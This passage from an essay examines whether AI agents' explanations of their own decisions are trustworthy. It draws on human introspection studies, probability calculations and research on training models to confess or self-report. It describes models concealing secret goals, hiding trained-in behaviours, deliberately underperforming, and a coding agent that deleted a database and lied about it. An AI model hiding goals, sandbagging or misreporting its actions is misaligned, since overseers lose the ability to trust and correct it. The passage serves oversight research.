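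Later critics disputed how much this proves. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, whereas many of Nisbett and Wilson's examples relied on questions asked afterwards. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the position of the stockings may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. A shopper who examines the stockings from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse, will choose the last pair if they all seem equally good. If she said she had compared their quality, she would be right. A model that follows a hint through many slightly biased steps could give a similarly incomplete but partly correct account.

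Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more striking failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many then justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

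However, the swap happened after the choice, so the experiment shows that people will explain a false record of their decision, not that they can't explain a real one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws the same distinction for models, since a model asked to justify an answer it did not choose is not reporting on a decision. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, with an interviewer who helped some participants recall how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, so people's access to their reasons depends partly on how they are asked.

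A shopper's mistake does not make an agent's explanation any more accurate. But it would be unreasonable to count a report as evidence only when it comes from infallible access, because then no human testimony would count.

People also have reason to believe each other because they know each other's records, have similar minds, and may punish a witness who lies. An agent's report lacks most of this support. However, an operator can often rerun an agent with one detail changed, which is impossible with a shopper who has already chosen her stockings. Where rerunning is easy, it makes sense to demand more proof of an agent's reasons than of a person's.

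### How far an admission or a silence should move us

A report can make a claim more or less likely without proving it. How much the likelihood changes depends on how often the model makes that report when the claim is true, compared with when it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt contains a hint that drives the model's answer 30% of the time. The model reports the hint's influence in 25% of those cases, the rate Young cites for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and falsely reports it in 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, the hint drives 300, and the model reports its influence in 75 of them. The model also makes 7 false reports among the other 700.

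probability after an admission = 75 ÷ (75 + 7) = 0.91

probability after silence = 225 ÷ (225 + 693) = 0.25

An admission raises the probability from 30% to about 91%, while silence lowers it only to about 25%. This is because the model is 25 times as likely to make an admission when it is true as when it is false, but stays silent most of the time in both cases.

This makes the rate of false admissions critical. The 91% is what researchers call precision, the share of admissions that are true. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports precision in its hint tests because a model that always mentioned the hint would otherwise look perfectly open. With everything else in the example unchanged, the results are:

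| False-admission rate | Probability after an admission | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 25% |
| 5% | 68% | 25% |
| 10% | 52% | 26% |
| 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 39% |

If the model credits the hint in more than about 11% of the cases where the hint did not drive the answer, then the hint probably did not drive the answer even when the model says it did. At 25%, the admission is no evidence at all, because the model makes it equally often whether or not it is true.

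How much an admission proves also depends on how often hints drive answers. If they drove only 3% of answers, an admission would raise the probability that a hint drove the answer to just 44%, even with a false-admission rate of 1%. An operator therefore cannot apply the precision measured in a laboratory test full of hints to ordinary calls.

A model's silence about an influence is informative only if the model usually mentions the influences that affect it. If it mentioned them 90% of the time, close to the rate of the best model in Young's study, silence would lower the probability of an influence from 30% to about 4%. Interpreting an explicit denial requires knowing how often the model denies influences that were present and how often it denies ones that were absent. If it always denies both, a denial leaves the probability at 30%.

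### Training models to report on themselves

Several groups have tried to raise the share of true admissions through training. In 2025 OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the training rewarded honesty in the confession regardless of task performance, and the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. With separate rewards, a model loses no task reward by admitting a shortcut. But the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so the training could in theory also affect how well the model works.

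In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a much simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as to book only one airline's expensive flights. The original model always denied having a hidden goal, while the trained one nearly always admitted it. The trained model made false admissions in 0% to 1% of cases and, depending on the task, revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details.

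This is a large improvement in candour, but the secret was in the model's prompt, where anyone with access could read it. The trained model also reported its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out, so its admission did not establish what it had done. In an actual incident, what the model did may be the main question. Li, Phuong and Tan cite reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live company database and then lied to the user about it.

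Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to report accurately what caused their answers. In one experiment, they recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, and 8.9% for Qwen without this training.

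The gap between Qwen and Llama suggests that Qwen used something about itself that Llama lacked. But Qwen may only have been doing the task again, a possibility that also applies to Binder and colleagues' test of self-prediction. The trained copy was also describing the original Qwen, and training had made the two different. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods wherever the stakes are high.

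In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that was trained into a model and did not appear in its prompt. They trained many copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its quirk. They attached the adapter to 56 new models that had learned to hide a worrying behaviour. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter and in 53% with the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, so wrong guesses did not lower the score.

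Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports. Two of their test models deliberately underperformed on some tasks. With the adapter, these models reported doing so in 33.0% of responses, but other misaligned models falsely reported it in 15.8%. At those rates, one report would raise a probability of 30% to only about 47% in the calculation above.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter method on other models. The method found some implanted behaviours almost every time and others never. For those it never found, it reported a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter on each model's training data, detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It is of little use to an auditor without that data.

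#### Acceptable reports and accurate ones

One objection to all such training is that a model may learn to give the reports its trainers accept. If a judge rewards convincing explanations, the model can improve its score by becoming more convincing. The objection is especially serious for confessions, because a model that learned to confess whenever a task looked suspicious would seem honest unless someone checked how often its confessions were false.

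To tell whether a model's reports are accurate or merely acceptable, researchers need cases in which the accurate report differs from the acceptable one, preferably of a kind that was absent from training. Karvonen and colleagues built such cases from real conversations. An investigating agent noticed something odd in a model's response, proposed causes and tested each by editing the prompt and running the model again. A proposed cause counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. These labels were based on measured behaviour rather than a judge's opinion, and the false causes were plausible enough for the investigator to have tested them.

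Models trained to predict these results improved on new investigations, prompts from a different source and hint tests, none of which were in their training. This is good evidence that they had not just memorised what to say about one kind of case. By contrast, an earlier method cited in the paper gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

Two doubts remain. Training improved the models' yes-or-no answers about whether a specific cause had affected their behaviour, but it had mixed results for open-ended explanations, which are what a caller wants when she asks "why?". A model could also learn to predict its own behaviour as a well-informed outsider would. Its reports would then be useful forecasts, but they wouldn't draw on the access to its own reasoning that the argument for believing self-reports assumes.

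### Which evidence about the refund to trust

Suppose first that the customer typed her complaint. She wrote "fifty", the log shows a refund of fifteen, and the agent says she asked for fifteen. The log is enough to refute the agent's claim, but it doesn't explain the mistake, which could have come from another line on the invoice or from a limit on refunds. If the agent's written reasoning mentions a limit of fifteen dollars, the operator can raise the limit and run the case again. A different refund would show that the limit was a cause, even though the agent left it out of its explanation.

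The premise that an agent has access to what it reports on is even weaker for voice agents, because a cascade's text model has no access to the sound, and a separate speaking component may have no access to the decision. Whatever the design, an agent would probably say "because that is what you asked for" after almost any refund, so this explanation should hardly change anyone's estimate of the cause.

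For most purposes, the available evidence ranks as follows, with the strongest first:

| Evidence | When it appears | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | As the payment goes through | That the agent sent fifteen dollars, and when | Gives no reason |
| Written reasoning | Usually before the payment | The amount and rule the agent was working with | Can omit what shaped it |
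| Spoken remark | Before or during the payment | What the speaking part took the request to be | May have no connection with the reasoning |
| Later explanation | After the payment | A possible cause to test | Can be plausible and unrelated to the decision |

The log ranks first as evidence because it does not depend on the agent's account of itself. Written reasoning ranks above a later explanation because it can affect the decision, as it did when Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence about Einstein. A spoken remark ranks between written reasoning and a later explanation, because it is useful evidence of what the agent heard if it restates the request but shows very little if it is a stock phrase.

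Which kind of evidence is stronger can depend on the question. If the agent later admits that it was unsure of the amount, and tests have shown that it seldom makes false admissions, that admission may reveal more than a page of confident reasoning. Two kinds of evidence can also agree without being independent. A model that can reread its chain of thought may repeat it when asked for an explanation, and the explanation will then leave out whatever the chain of thought left out.

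Reading the activations does not yet settle such questions. Karvonen and colleagues gave an investigating agent three tools that describe a model's activations in words, and none of them helped it predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Rerunning the case is more informative. For the refund, the operator could replay the recording many times, replacing "fifty" with "sixty" in half of the runs, and see whether the refund changed.

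The caller cannot do any of this because she has only the spoken remark and the later explanation. If she disputes the missing thirty-five dollars, the operator should therefore check the log and the recording before relying on anything the agent said about the call.
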